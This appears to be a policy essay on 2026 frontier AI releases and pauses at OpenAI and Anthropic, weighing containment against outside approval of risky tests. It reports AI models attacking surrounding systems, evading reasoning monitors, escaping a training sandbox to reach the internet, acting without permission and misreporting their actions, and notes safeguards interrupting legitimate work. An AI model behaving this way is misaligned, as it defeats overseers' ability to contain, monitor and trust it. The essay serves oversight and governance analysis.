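### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI began the release two days later and did not need consent from anyone outside the company.

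OpenAI's published evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July breach. Without the extra safeguards OpenAI adds to its public products, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with hacking, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

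The second result is encouraging, but a test modelled on the last incident may not predict the next one well. On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how this test related to Astra's training and to add that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The company's decision-makers may have understood this already, but readers didn't get the fuller explanation until six days after the release.

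OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed a weakness in the monitors that read Astra's written reasoning to catch unauthorised behaviour. Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol does and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because other tests found it less likely to break restrictions in the first place. That could be a reasonable judgement, but it relies heavily on those tests, and which model looks safer depends on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute found that in simulations Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out one kind of unauthorised attack, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

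OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. The company must have considered what restricted users would lose, because it warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted. But *Path to Astra* doesn't estimate the loss or compare it with the harm that the restrictions would prevent.

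### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Unless they halted the agent before stopping the whole run, they seem to have missed that target by about two hours.

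OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, teams of its agents tried to break out of the research environment and found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them reach the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October.

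While that pause was in force, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its safety staff had found that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had done. It was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company needed to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

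This decision is evidence that a company can withhold a product even when releasing it would be profitable. But it came after weeks of public criticism, and OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have made the same decision from the same test results when there was less public and political attention.

The public also knows less about the refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra than about the release of GPT-6 Astra, because developers normally publish system cards only for models they release. Most of what is known about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from what Jain told reporters. Its scores, the threshold it had to meet, and how far short it fell are not public. US review boards for human research, by contrast, must explain refusals but not approvals.

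Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to train the model further for later GPT-6 versions instead of discarding it. Meanwhile, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside verification of their safety. Such an order would take the final decision on deployment away from the company.

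### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January. The pause was a precaution, whereas OpenAI's pauses were responses to incidents, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up new computing systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Dario Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

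Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. That is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants as a general rule for much more capable models.

The delay shows that a developer can hold back a training run under commercial pressure. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and Amodei called the delays costly. But the company set the conditions for resuming and will judge for itself whether it has met them.

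### Was approval missing, or containment?

The Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released, and the September incident happened during training. A review that began at release would have come too late for both. Some of the models in the other incidents may already have been on sale, but reviewers who approved their release wouldn't necessarily have looked at how developers would test them afterwards.

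One reply is that OpenAI needed a better sandbox more than it needed approval for its tests. OpenAI's own account supports this: based on tests it ran after the July breach, the company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. If so, a rule requiring equivalent safeguards for every test could have worked without anyone approving individual tests. Reviewers might also have missed the sandbox's weaknesses, since OpenAI's own engineers did. This explanation suits OpenAI, which can then describe the breach as an engineering mistake it has now fixed, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the fixes.

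Public safeguards can't cover every test. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. Testers may also need to switch off some safeguards to find out how dangerous a model could be. The sandbox must then contain the model without them, and someone must decide before the test whether it is strong enough.

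OpenAI made a decision of this kind in August, when it introduced new security requirements, attacked its own research environment to test it, and restarted its largest run on the 28th. The September incident came 23 days later, though it isn't clear that the model was part of that run. The exercise during the second pause revealed further ways out. A reviewer who had insisted on that exercise before the restart might have prevented the incident, but the right test is much easier to name in hindsight.

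The evidence that outsiders can find gaps is better. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI reported fixing all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. An approval requirement would make a developer wait for that verification.

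Better containment and prior approval are therefore compatible. The safety cases for training that OpenAI proposed in September would require evidence of containment before training could go ahead. The incidents are fairly strong evidence that someone outside the team should check the conditions of a risky test before it starts. They are weaker evidence that a government body should do the checking, because none of the accounts describes officials reviewing a test beforehand, and officials might have done no better than the company.

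A reviewer could also ask whether a test needs tens of thousands of agents, much as animal ethics committees ask whether fewer animals would be enough. OpenAI might have learned as much at less risk by using fewer agents or by first checking that the tasks were possible. An engineer working to strengthen the sandbox has no particular reason to ask whether the test itself could be changed in these ways.

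A review limited to catastrophic risk might have let the July test go ahead, because the damage appears to have been far below the $1 billion threshold in several bills. Reviewers would need a rule that also covers smaller harms to outsiders, or one that treats an escape as serious whatever damage it causes.

These cases also can't show how often tests go wrong or how many incidents approval would prevent. Anthropic found breaches of three organisations in 141,000 runs, which suggests that breaches are rare in any one run, but a company that runs huge numbers of tests can still expect some. The known incidents are only those that developers detected and disclosed, and Google's late disclosure suggests that others may still be unknown. No comparable developer worked under an approval requirement over the same months, so there is no comparison for measuring its effect.

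### Did anyone compare harms with benefits?

| Decision | Who decided | Main reason given | What the announcements include about benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Department of Commerce | National security, in an unpublished order | Nothing known from the order |
| Pausing training and testing, July to October | OpenAI | Breaches, and Astra's growing abilities | General mention of costs and delays to research |
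| Releasing GPT-6 Astra with restrictions | OpenAI | Safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm | Value to defenders; a warning about interrupted work |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Behaviour below the company's bar | Greater persistence on difficult tasks |
| Delaying the next model's training | Anthropic | A higher standard of safety | The benefits of AI in general |

None of the companies' announcements compares a model's expected harms with its expected benefits. OpenAI came closest when it explained why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the same trait made the model more useful and more likely to exceed its authority, but it published no estimate of either effect. Amodei's November essay does weigh benefits against risks, but for AI development as a whole. As KTVU quotes him, he considers a complete stop undesirable partly because "there are great benefits to AI", which doesn't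 help decide whether six weeks is the right delay for one model.

The omission in the OpenAI decisions begins with the company's framework, which doesn't formally count benefits. In internal papers, staff may still have compared a general release with a restricted one, and the Department of Commerce may have made the same comparison in June.

A company whose agents are attacking someone else's computers should stop them at once, without a full comparison of harms and benefits. It has time to prepare one before deciding whether to restart them. By 28 August OpenAI knew roughly what its new monitoring cost and which work was still on hold. It could have set out what would be lost by waiting another month and which further tests the delay would allow.
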